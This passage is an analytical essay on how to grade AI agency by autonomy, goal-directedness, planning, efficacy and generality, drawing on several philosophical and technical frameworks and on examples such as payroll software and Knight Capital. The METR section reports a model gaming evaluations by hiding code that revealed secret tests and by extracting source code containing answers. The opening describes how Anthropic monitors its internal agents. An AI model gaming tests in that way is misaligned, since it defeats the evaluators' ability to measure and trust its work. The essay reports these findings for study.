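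Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might overrate work that it or a sibling model did, or treat a confident summary in a chat channel as proof that the AI had done most of the job. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Rating errors alone probably do not explain such a large rise, unless the raters or the record-keeping changed along the way. The exact figure is much less certain than the rise itself, and no other laboratory's figure yet exists to compare it with.

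Anthropic also disclosed how it monitors these agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. People approved almost none of the actions, but all of them passed through an outside control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this when they say that direction can come from another AI system or control mechanism. An agent can therefore act without human direction and still be under direction, a distinction that will matter more as companies hand the checking to software.

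### People who work to a script

Many jobs leave people little discretion, although comparisons with people usually assume that they are free to decide how to act. Suppose that a company's manual tells the payroll clerk to pay nothing when a timesheet is missing and to refer the case to her supervisor, while an AI system handling the same problem has permission to search the calendar, ask the manager and decide the amount. The AI system has more discretion than the clerk, whose work roughly fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 0, at which a system acts only as the principal dictates.

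The clerk could do the whole job if she were allowed to, but the coding agent that waits for approval could also carry on without it. If her unused ability counts towards her autonomy, the agent's must count too. A fair comparison looks at what both are permitted to do or what both are able to do. The clerk has less autonomy than the software beside her if we compare permissions, but almost certainly more if we compare abilities, since she can also notice that the manual is wrong, take the matter up with someone else, or look for another job.

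She can also choose to break her script. If an employee is about to miss his rent, she can pay him and take the consequences. An approval screen is enforced by the product surrounding the agent, which holds the agent's command until someone clicks. The payroll program consists of its rules, so no other part of it could depart from them. A scripted employee therefore keeps some discretion that her job description leaves out, and she uses it whenever a case comes up that the manual's writers did not foresee.

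Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one does not micromanage the other and leaves them free to defect. By that definition, the company does not trust its clerk very much, but this does not mean it trusts the software more. Bryson thinks powerful systems call for accountability instead of trust, and the company may give the software more room simply because it can log and check everything the software does. Anthropic similarly suggests that agents caught on first in programming because people can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

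## Pursuing goals and planning ahead

A payroll clerk who departs from procedure so that an employee can pay his rent has a goal, and anyone who knows that goal can predict much of what she will do. If the bank rejects the payment, she will probably look for another way to get him the money. A payroll program would stop with an error message in the same situation. But its designers might also say it is trying to pay people correctly, and it is not obvious why they would be wrong.

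### The intentional stance

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps to predict what the system does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes two of the strategies for prediction that he distinguishes. In the physical stance, an observer predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. A falling stone has no goal by Dennett's standard, because saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the whole path.

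Dung uses this idea for the lower level of his goal-directedness dimension. He adds that the system must aim for certain states in many different situations and try to maintain them when something disturbs them. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because you can predict what it will show for 17 × 23 by doing the multiplication, and saying that it wants to be right adds nothing. A chess engine does, since a fair player can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to capture the queen, while almost nobody could do so by tracing its code.

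The thermostat is a borderline case of pursuing a goal. Dennett considers it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues explain why it barely qualifies. The rule "start heating when the temperature falls below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so an observer gains little by describing the thermostat as having a goal. The payroll program is a weaker case. If someone types in the wrong hours, it pays the wrong wage and never corrects it, so correct pay is not a state that it maintains.

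Dung thinks that we can best predict what large language models do by assuming their goal is to predict text accurately. That fits a model trained only on text prediction, but probably not a chat model later trained to be helpful and to refuse some requests. We can predict much of a coding agent's behaviour by assuming it wants the tests to pass. An observer who knew every detail of the machine might be able to predict its behaviour without assuming any goals. Dung answers that the goals are objective patterns in behaviour, and that treating the system as having goals only helps us see them, though whether agency depends on the observer is a wider dispute.

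### Goals and habits

According to Dung, a highly goal-directed system must not only be predictable in this way but also have what psychologists call goal-directed control, as opposed to habitual control. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) found a way to tell the two kinds of control apart in rats.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received a second kind, which arrived whatever they did.
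2. With no lever to press, the rats ate one of the two foods and then received an injection that made them ill. Half of them became averse to the food they had worked for, and the other half to the free food.
3. The experimenters gave the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. The experimenters withheld food in the last step because a rat that pressed and tasted a pellet it now disliked could have learned from that experience alone that pressing was bad. To press less without that experience, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced this food, and that they no longer wanted it. The second group shows that illness had not just made the rats sluggish.

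Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the same treatment. Their pressing had become a habit. Similarly, a person might drive to the old office out of habit on the first Monday after a move.

The difference comes down to what the animal or machine stores. Under goal-directed control, it has separate estimates of what each action leads to and of how good each outcome is, and it combines them:

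Value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the action) × (value of that outcome)

Suppose that pressing a lever brings a rat a pellet one time in five and that a pellet is worth 5, so a press is worth 1. If illness changes the pellet's value to −5, then under goal-directed control the value of a press falls to −1 at once, because the rat works it out from the pellet's value. Under habitual control, the rat stores only the value of the press, which remains 1 until further presses turn out badly. These two kinds of control roughly correspond to model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards with or without a model of what its actions lead to. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that model-based systems already act for reasons, which Dung disputes.

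A similar test would be possible on a coding agent. When the agent is halfway through building an export feature, its user could mention that the customer who wanted it has cancelled the contract. If the agent stops work on the feature or asks whether to continue, it has connected the task to a purpose that no longer holds. The user mentions the cancellation without telling the agent to stop, because a program can obey a stop command without representing the value of anything.

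### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a series of actions and considers two explanations. If the system is a device, it follows a table that maps what it senses to what it does. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it, with some rate of error. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each and applies Bayes' rule:

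P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and *D* is their probability averaged over all the devices.

One test of whether a system is better described as a device or an agent used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices react only to the square ahead and the last move, while the possible agents each head for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by over 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still came out as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. A triangle that changed its target halfway counted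 as an agent only when the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

The result depends heavily on which explanations the observer includes. The observer classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, and Orseau and colleagues regard its behaviour as typical of a system without purposes. But all four possible goals were balloons, so the observer could not consider "avoid the walls" as a goal. The observer also rated random movement as 92 per cent likely to come from a device, but that figure only compares the two explanations, and neither predicted the movement well.

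### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. It might mistake a rock for an agent because the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, even though the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

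Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Left becomes the better choice if an experimenter either moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left is an agent by this definition.

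The same kind of experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse stands, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice. This shows that it wanted to be in a particular square only to get the cheese.

The thermostat, which met all of Franklin and Graesser's conditions, fails this test. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing when training ends. The payroll program also passes only when counted together with its developers, who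 rewrite the rules when tax rates change. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

The coding agent is harder to classify. Its underlying model does not change while it works, but if a familiar command starts deleting files instead of copying them, the agent may notice the missing files and use another command. That could count as a new policy or as the old policy responding to new information. Since the agent adapts within one job and without its developers' help, it seems closer to the mouse than to the thermostat.

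This account needs experiments, and the experimenter must make sure the system can find out about each change. The proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that every agent always chooses the best action, but mice and clerks don't always do this. The method also only determines whether a system is an agent, not its degree of agency.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

Two of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents* later helped to develop a measure that does have degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a system as goal-directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour better than chance does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

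MEG = max over *m* of E [ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

In this formula, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is the information it has when it acts, and *n* is the number of actions it could have taken. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The model *m* represents a system that pursues the goal in question with some level of competence. For each level, *m* is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so *m* includes no assumptions beyond the goal and the level. The formula takes the score of the *m* that best predicts the system and subtracts the score of pure guessing.

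A simple example is a thermostat that can turn the heating on or off. Suppose only one action serves the goal at any moment, and mistakes are equally bad in a warm room and a cold one. Guessing then scores log₂(1/2) = −1 bit.

- If the thermostat always chooses the right action, the best model gives that action a probability of 1. Its score is log₂ 1 = 0, so MEG is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.
- If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the best model gives the right action a probability of 0.9. Its average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47, so MEG is about 0.53 bits.
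- If it is right half the time, MEG is zero.

The measure falls quickly when a system makes mistakes, and one error in ten lowers the score by nearly half. A system that always fails, however, scores the same as one that always succeeds. A thermostat with crossed wires that always does the wrong thing gets 1 bit, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that anyone who prefers a negative score can add a minus sign.

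A high score does not always mean that a system pursues goals strongly in the ordinary sense. The score adds up over decisions, so a thermostat that makes one correct decision a minute scores 1,440 bits in a day, while a chess player who makes 40 moves with about 30 options each can score at most about 196 bits. MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random, and more decisions provide more evidence. To compare systems, one would at least need to divide each score by the number of decisions.

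They tried the measure on a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Scores fell as the agent's moves became more random. Enlarging the goal to make it easier also lowered scores, from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, though the score with four was slightly higher, at 18.9. More ways of behaving succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

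### Whether every rule has a goal

An old objection to all of this is that any system that follows a fixed rule can be described as perfectly maximising a utility function (a score for how good each result is). The function gives 1 when the system follows the rule and 0 when it does not. By this standard, the payroll program has the goal of applying exactly its own tax tables, and a stone has the goal of falling exactly as it does. If every system that follows a rule has a goal in this sense, then saying that a system has a goal tells us nothing about it.

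MacDermott and colleagues concede that any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions, so they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They instead consider only goals about the results of a system's actions, such as where the agent ends up on the grid. This helps when results depend on much besides the action, but it helps little with payroll, where the money normally arrives exactly as the program specified. A goal such as "each balance matches what the tables give for this timesheet" refers only to timesheets and balances, but it still restates the program's rules.

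They also mention a second solution, penalising complicated goals. Fully stating the payroll program's supposed goal would mean including every tax band and overtime rule, so the statement would be as long as the program. A chess engine's goal, "win the game", is far shorter than its code. This is close to Dennett's original point. The weakness of such a penalty is that the length of a description depends on the language the observer uses.

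For payroll, the best way to tell a clerk from a program is Kenton and colleagues' test, which checks whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. If the bank began to deduct a fee from every transfer, a clerk who wants people to get their full wages would add the fee to each payment once she heard about it, while the program would keep sending the old amounts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the circumstances in which a system has been observed, so the clerk and the program would look equally goal-directed in a month when nothing unusual happened. They suggest that running the measure on experiments like this one might fix the problem.

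### Planning

A system can pursue a goal without planning, as a thermostat does. Dung measures planning by how far ahead a system can predict what will happen or make decisions that depend on one another. Following Butlin, he holds that planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value, the value something has because it makes a later result possible. For example, when a coding agent writes a test before fixing a bug, the test has instrumental value because it will later show whether the fix worked.

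Dung adds that the system must have learned this sensitivity. The payroll program has to calculate tax before it issues payments, but a programmer set that order. Reinforcement learning systems meet the minimum because they are trained to maximize their total reward over time, which teaches them to accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Dung expects to find minimal planning in all mammals and in many other animals.

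Dung's learning requirement has some strange results. A traditional chess engine, with rules and scoring written by hand, may examine positions many moves ahead and give up a piece for a later advantage. It has learned nothing, so it seems not to count as planning under this requirement. A model-free system never looks ahead. It stores a number for each action that reflects the rewards that usually followed, and this is enough for minimal planning. Dung requires learning because planning should involve some flexibility, but the engine can work out a response to a position nobody has seen, which seems flexible enough.

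It can also be hard to tell from behaviour how far ahead a system is aiming. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later result only through some intermediate state, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the result. An agent with a goal for next week, they write, "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". Researchers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the later result. But someone who watches a student revise every evening may not be able to tell whether she wants to pass the exam, become a doctor or simply know the subject.

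### How complex the goal is

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and treat planning as part of it. They compare a goal to a maze, which is harder if it is large, has many junctions or requires several things at once. Goals are also more complex when they conflict, as when a drone must search a wide area while saving energy, or when they come with conditions, such as "achieve X without letting Y happen". The table uses their examples.

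| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | It pursues no goal, so it is not an agent | None given |
| GC.1 | It pursues a single goal fairly directly | An agent that summarises documents |
| GC.2 | It pursues a single goal through a more complex series of actions | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| GC.3 | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
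| GC.4 | It breaks a goal into many subgoals that it must balance and put in order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; Waymo's self-driving car |
| GC.5 | It does all of this, generates goals of its own without limit and interprets vague ones | None given |

By this wording, the thermostat belongs at GC.1. The payroll program carries out many steps in order, but its designers divided the job into those steps, so it probably belongs no higher than GC.2.

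The scale does not measure how far ahead a system looks, since it places AlphaGo below ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning needed to divide up sufficiently complex goals, whereas AlphaGo plays a long game in which early moves matter much later. The chatbot ranks higher because people can give it complicated requests. Level 5 also combines two very different abilities, interpreting vague goals and inventing new ones. A coding agent that makes sense of "tidy this up" is only interpreting a goal.

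They suggest several ways to measure complexity, including the length of the shortest description of the goal and the number of steps needed to reach it. These measures also conflict with each other. "Win at Go" is short to state but takes many moves, while "apply the tax code correctly" takes volumes to describe but may take a few seconds per employee to carry out. As a practical substitute, they propose comparing the tasks a system can complete with the effort people need for them, citing work from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

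### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's measure in 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need becomes the length of each task. A model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to show how its success declines as the tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

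Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *b* is how steeply success declines as *t* increases, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, and if *b* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

By 2026 the tasks used to measure the best models were becoming too easy for them. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR then had. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra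 can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide. Faisal adds that the models still do worse than people at work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

Very long tasks take a lot of resources to make and to time, so evaluators tend to have few of them. METR (2026) used five tasks in its September capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5, including a low-budget version of a public AI research contest and a set of conceptual reasoning problems. Five tasks are too few to fit a reliable curve, though evaluators can still learn a good deal from them about a model's strengths.

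Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, because evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI's figures on its own agents give him some support. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. On these tasks, a 50% horizon would be a few hours at most, rather than a week.

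The same OpenAI figures show that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent at writing code to run models. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. A time horizon therefore describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, so METR's and OpenAI's figures can both be correct.

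METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans. A clerk might take two days to check 400 timesheets, but each check is independent of the others. A strong chess player may need only ten minutes to find a sacrifice that gains an advantage eight moves later. A model that can only check the timesheets has a longer horizon than one that can only find the sacrifice, though it may not plan at all. Longer software tasks usually contain more steps that depend on earlier ones, so the horizon is some evidence of planning. To measure planning, METR would have to vary the dependence between steps separately from the length of the task.

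The time horizon also does not show whose goals a model pursues. METR chooses the tasks, and a model that completes them all might never start anything on its own. It might not even be pursuing the goal it was given. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, and METR thinks the wording of its prompts may also affect how often models cheat. A model that is trying to write a working program behaves the same as one that is only trying to pass the tests, until the second model finds a way to pass them without a working program.

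## Power to change the world and range of tasks

A payroll clerk with an excellent plan for paying everyone can't carry it out if the company has blocked her access to the bank. The block limits her efficacy, which is one dimension of agency. Dung calls a being efficacious if its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without someone else's mediation or intervention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade efficacy, and they add a dimension that Dung leaves out, generality (the range of tasks and settings a system can handle).

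### The person's place in the control loop

Dung grades efficacy by the part a person plays in controlling what happens.

- No efficacy: the person is fully "in the loop". The system only presents information, and the person acts on it. The image classifier and the chat-only language model belong here.
- Low efficacy: the person is "on the loop". The system acts, while the person supervises, corrects and assists it. A coding agent whose user watches it work is an example.
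- High efficacy: the system acts on the physical world and achieves its goals with no human help or monitoring, as animals do.

Dung also gives low efficacy to computer-controlled characters in video games, because the world they affect is only virtual. His scale therefore depends on who carries out the action, who is watching and what kind of world the action changes. Including who is watching is a problem because, as the scale is worded, a technician's efficacy drops from high to low when her manager starts to supervise her, even if she can still do everything she could before. Supervision seems to belong with autonomy, which Dung considers conceptually independent of efficacy, so it would probably be cleaner to leave supervision out when grading efficacy.

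### The kind of environment

For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy depends on how much control a system has within its environment and on how much that environment matters to human life. An AI that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts directly on tangible objects, and its effects may be irreversible.

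| Environment | System only observes | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that only observes is always rated E.0. For all other systems, each step down or to the right in the table adds one level, so complete control of a simulation ranks the same as slight control over physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the table only as initial guidance. They accept that the weights may need to change, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

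The table has no obvious place for a bank balance, because a balance is neither a simulation nor a tangible object, and a payroll program changes it without a person in between. The same is true of a company's files and most of what office software changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face this problem when they rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They describe it as working mainly in a mediated environment but able to affect the world more directly by calling other software, and they rate it E.3.

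Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate impact on a scale from 0 to 1, where impact is constrained below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67 upwards. To measure control, they mention "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is an agent's capacity to influence what it will sense later through its actions. An agent that will sense the same thing whatever it does has zero empowerment. However, the measure ignores any effect the agent never senses, so if a program deletes a stranger's files and never checks the result, the deletion doesn't count towards its empowerment.

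### A person who cannot move

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but cannot move, except to communicate with their eyes. Dung concludes that they lack efficacy, which diminishes their agency, but that they are still agents and score high on all his other dimensions. He does not attribute this lack of efficacy to people with paraplegia, who have many ways to affect the world directly.

An agent doesn't need efficacy, at least in Dung's sense. A person with locked-in syndrome can want the window open, have reasons for wanting it and plan how to ask, but she needs a carer to open it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, she acts in a mediated environment and would probably get E.2, the level they give to ChatGPT-3.5. On Dung's scale, she and a chat model both have no efficacy. Neither scale distinguishes them, so whatever makes her clearly an agent must come from the other dimensions.

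Her efficacy also depends on her equipment. With a computer that she can control with her eyes, she can send an email or turn on the heating herself. This raises her efficacy, although her mind and body haven't changed. Likewise, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much efficacy an actor has in a particular situation than in general.

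### Whether persuading someone is acting on the world

Dung denies that an unaided language model has any efficacy, because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 some efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and decide. All three would presumably agree about what the model does, but they disagree about whether an effect that depends on another person's decision counts as efficacy.

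There is a good case for counting influence over other people as efficacy, because people are part of the world and changing someone's mind changes something in it. Some of the most powerful people also act almost entirely through others. A general who orders an attack may never touch a weapon. Dung's wording seems to imply, implausibly, that the general has no efficacy when she gives the order, because soldiers have to carry it out.

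But a reader can check an answer or reject it, and is usually responsible for the choice. Counting every influence as action would also include too much. A printed tide table would count as acting because it affects when captains leave port.

The tide table has no goal, though, and Dung counts only the effects of goal-directed behaviour. This suggests a way to distinguish acting on people from only informing them. If a chat model keeps changing its argument in response to a reader's objections until the reader agrees, it is adjusting its output to its effect on the reader, and it seems reasonable to say that it acts on them. An image classifier returns "suspicious" whether or not the technician pays attention, so it only informs her.

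Readers differ in how much they contribute when they act on a chat model's output. A doctor who examines the patient before following the model's suggestion contributes a lot, while someone who pastes every command the model writes into a computer without reading it contributes almost nothing. In the second case, the result is much the same as if the model had run the commands itself. Dung's scale puts both people fully in the loop.

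### Knight Capital

A program can have enormous effects without any discretion. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, used an automatic router called SMARS to send share orders to the market. SMARS took each customer's "parent" order and, where necessary, split it into smaller "child" orders for different trading venues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong with it on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure through several years:

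1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a parent order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August orders arrived with that setting on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders, because it no longer took account of how many shares it had already traded.

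SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 of the stocks, and the prices of those stocks moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

Human supervision didn't help much. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unwanted positions building up, but their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and could not stop the orders. To try to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

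SMARS had no discretion, because its code fixed what it would do with each order. The harm came from its speed and its direct access to the market. Dung's scale would give it low efficacy at most, since people were monitoring it and shares are not physical objects. That seems too low for a program that could move the prices of dozens of stocks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of an AI system that executes trades suggests they would rate it much higher.

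SMARS had the same access to the market when it worked properly. According to the SEC, it normally accounted for about one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. This normal trading may be a fairer measure of its efficacy than the accident, because efficacy is about achieving goals and nobody wanted the accidental trades.

Dung can also exclude SMARS by requiring a system to have at least minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any other dimension. A robot that moves at random therefore has no efficacy in his sense, even if it knocks things over, and neither does SMARS if it has no goals, however much it trades. This requirement excludes most conventional software, but for its lack of goals rather than its lack of power. If SMARS does have a goal, such as filling orders, it has more power over the world than most AI systems.

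Efficacy is therefore a poor way to distinguish AI from conventional software, partly because AI agents get much of their efficacy from conventional software. When an AI agent pays an employee, it typically calls a payment program that applies fixed rules. The agent chooses whether and when to pay, and the program gives it the power to pay.

### Levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by how many kinds of task a system can do. The models in their examples are from 2022 and 2024.

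| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None given |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None given |
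| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None given |

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold", so a system's generality depends on the threshold chosen. A chat model that can write a passable contract, poem and lab report is very general if the threshold is passable work, but much less general if each piece has to satisfy an expert.

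Generality also depends on which tasks are on the list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its list from human cognition, because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. It tests narrow abilities such as induction and associative memory, since a system might complete a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. That makes it hard to know when a system has reached one of the top two levels.

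No individual person reaches G.5 either, if that level requires the ability to do every task now. The technician can operate a scanner, calm a nervous patient and do her own accounts, but she probably can't translate Finnish or design a bridge. She would rank higher if the scale counted what she could learn to do.

The next table rates the six examples on both efficacy scales and the generality scale. Dung rates unaided language models, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a chat model and a model with tools. The other ratings are rough estimates based on the wording of the scales.

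| Example | Efficacy (Dung) | Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High, if it has a goal | E.3 | G.1 |
| Payroll program | None, unless it has a goal | E.2 or E.3 | G.1 |
| Image classifier | None | E.2, through the technician | G.1 |
| Chat-only language model | None | E.2 | G.3 |
| Coding agent | Low, while someone supervises it | E.3 | G.3 |
| Human technician | High | E.4 | G.3 or higher |

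The thermostat scores at least as high as the coding agent on both scales of efficacy. Generality separates AI from conventional software better, since the thermostat and the payroll program score at the bottom and both language models score well above them. But the image classifier also scores at the bottom, although it is AI.

### A chess engine and an office suite

Generality separates general-purpose AI from other software, but it does not separate all AI from conventional software. A chess engine may beat every human player, but it gets G.1, like the payroll program, because it plays only chess.

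Morris and colleagues use a grid that grades performance separately from generality. AlphaGo counts as "virtuoso" narrow AI, which means it performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the grid that lists calculator software as narrow "non-AI", at level 0. But a calculator does arithmetic better than any person, so level 0 can't be a grade of its performance. It reflects a distinction between AI and other software that was made beforehand and that the grid does not measure.

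An office suite raises the opposite problem, because people can do far more with it than it can do alone. On its own, the suite can sort a column or check spelling, which makes it a bundle of narrow programs. A person can use it to write a novel, run a budget or organise a wedding, but the person does these tasks and the suite only helps. If they counted as the suite's tasks, conventional software would have reached G.3 decades ago. The grid has a similar case under "general non-AI". Its example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which can handle very varied work because it passes small tasks to human workers.

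A coding agent also needs a person to tell it what to do, but its user can supply a goal, such as "make the export button work", while the suite's user has to supply nearly every step. Generality therefore separates the two only if it means the range of tasks that a system can complete from a request. Generality in this sense includes some of the discretion that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade under autonomy, so the two dimensions are not fully independent.

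Counting tasks would still overstate the agency of a large enough collection of fixed programs. A bank's software might handle wages, loans, fraud alerts and customer letters, all by rules. It would be more useful to ask what happens when someone requests a task that nobody prepared the system for. The bank would have to commission a new program, whereas a coding agent could at least attempt the task. Morris and colleagues make a related point when they include learning new skills among the tasks of a general system.

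### What 177,000 tools allow agents to do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 publicly available tools that give agents their efficacy. Developers published these tools between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. They package the tools in programs called MCP servers, which may each contain several.

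Stein used a language model to sort the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools let an agent read data, such as by searching the web. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, help it analyse something. Action tools let it change something outside itself, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81 per cent of the time.

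Action tools made up 36 per cent of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise mainly to tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers with tools for making payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The study also grades tools by generality, according to whether they give access to a constrained environment, such as one company's ticket system, or an unconstrained one, such as the open web. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads. A tool's generality is different from an agent's. Like the office suite, a browser tool can serve almost any purpose, but a person or model must decide what to do with it. The generality labels are less reliable, as experts agreed with the model's label only 72 per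 cent of the time.

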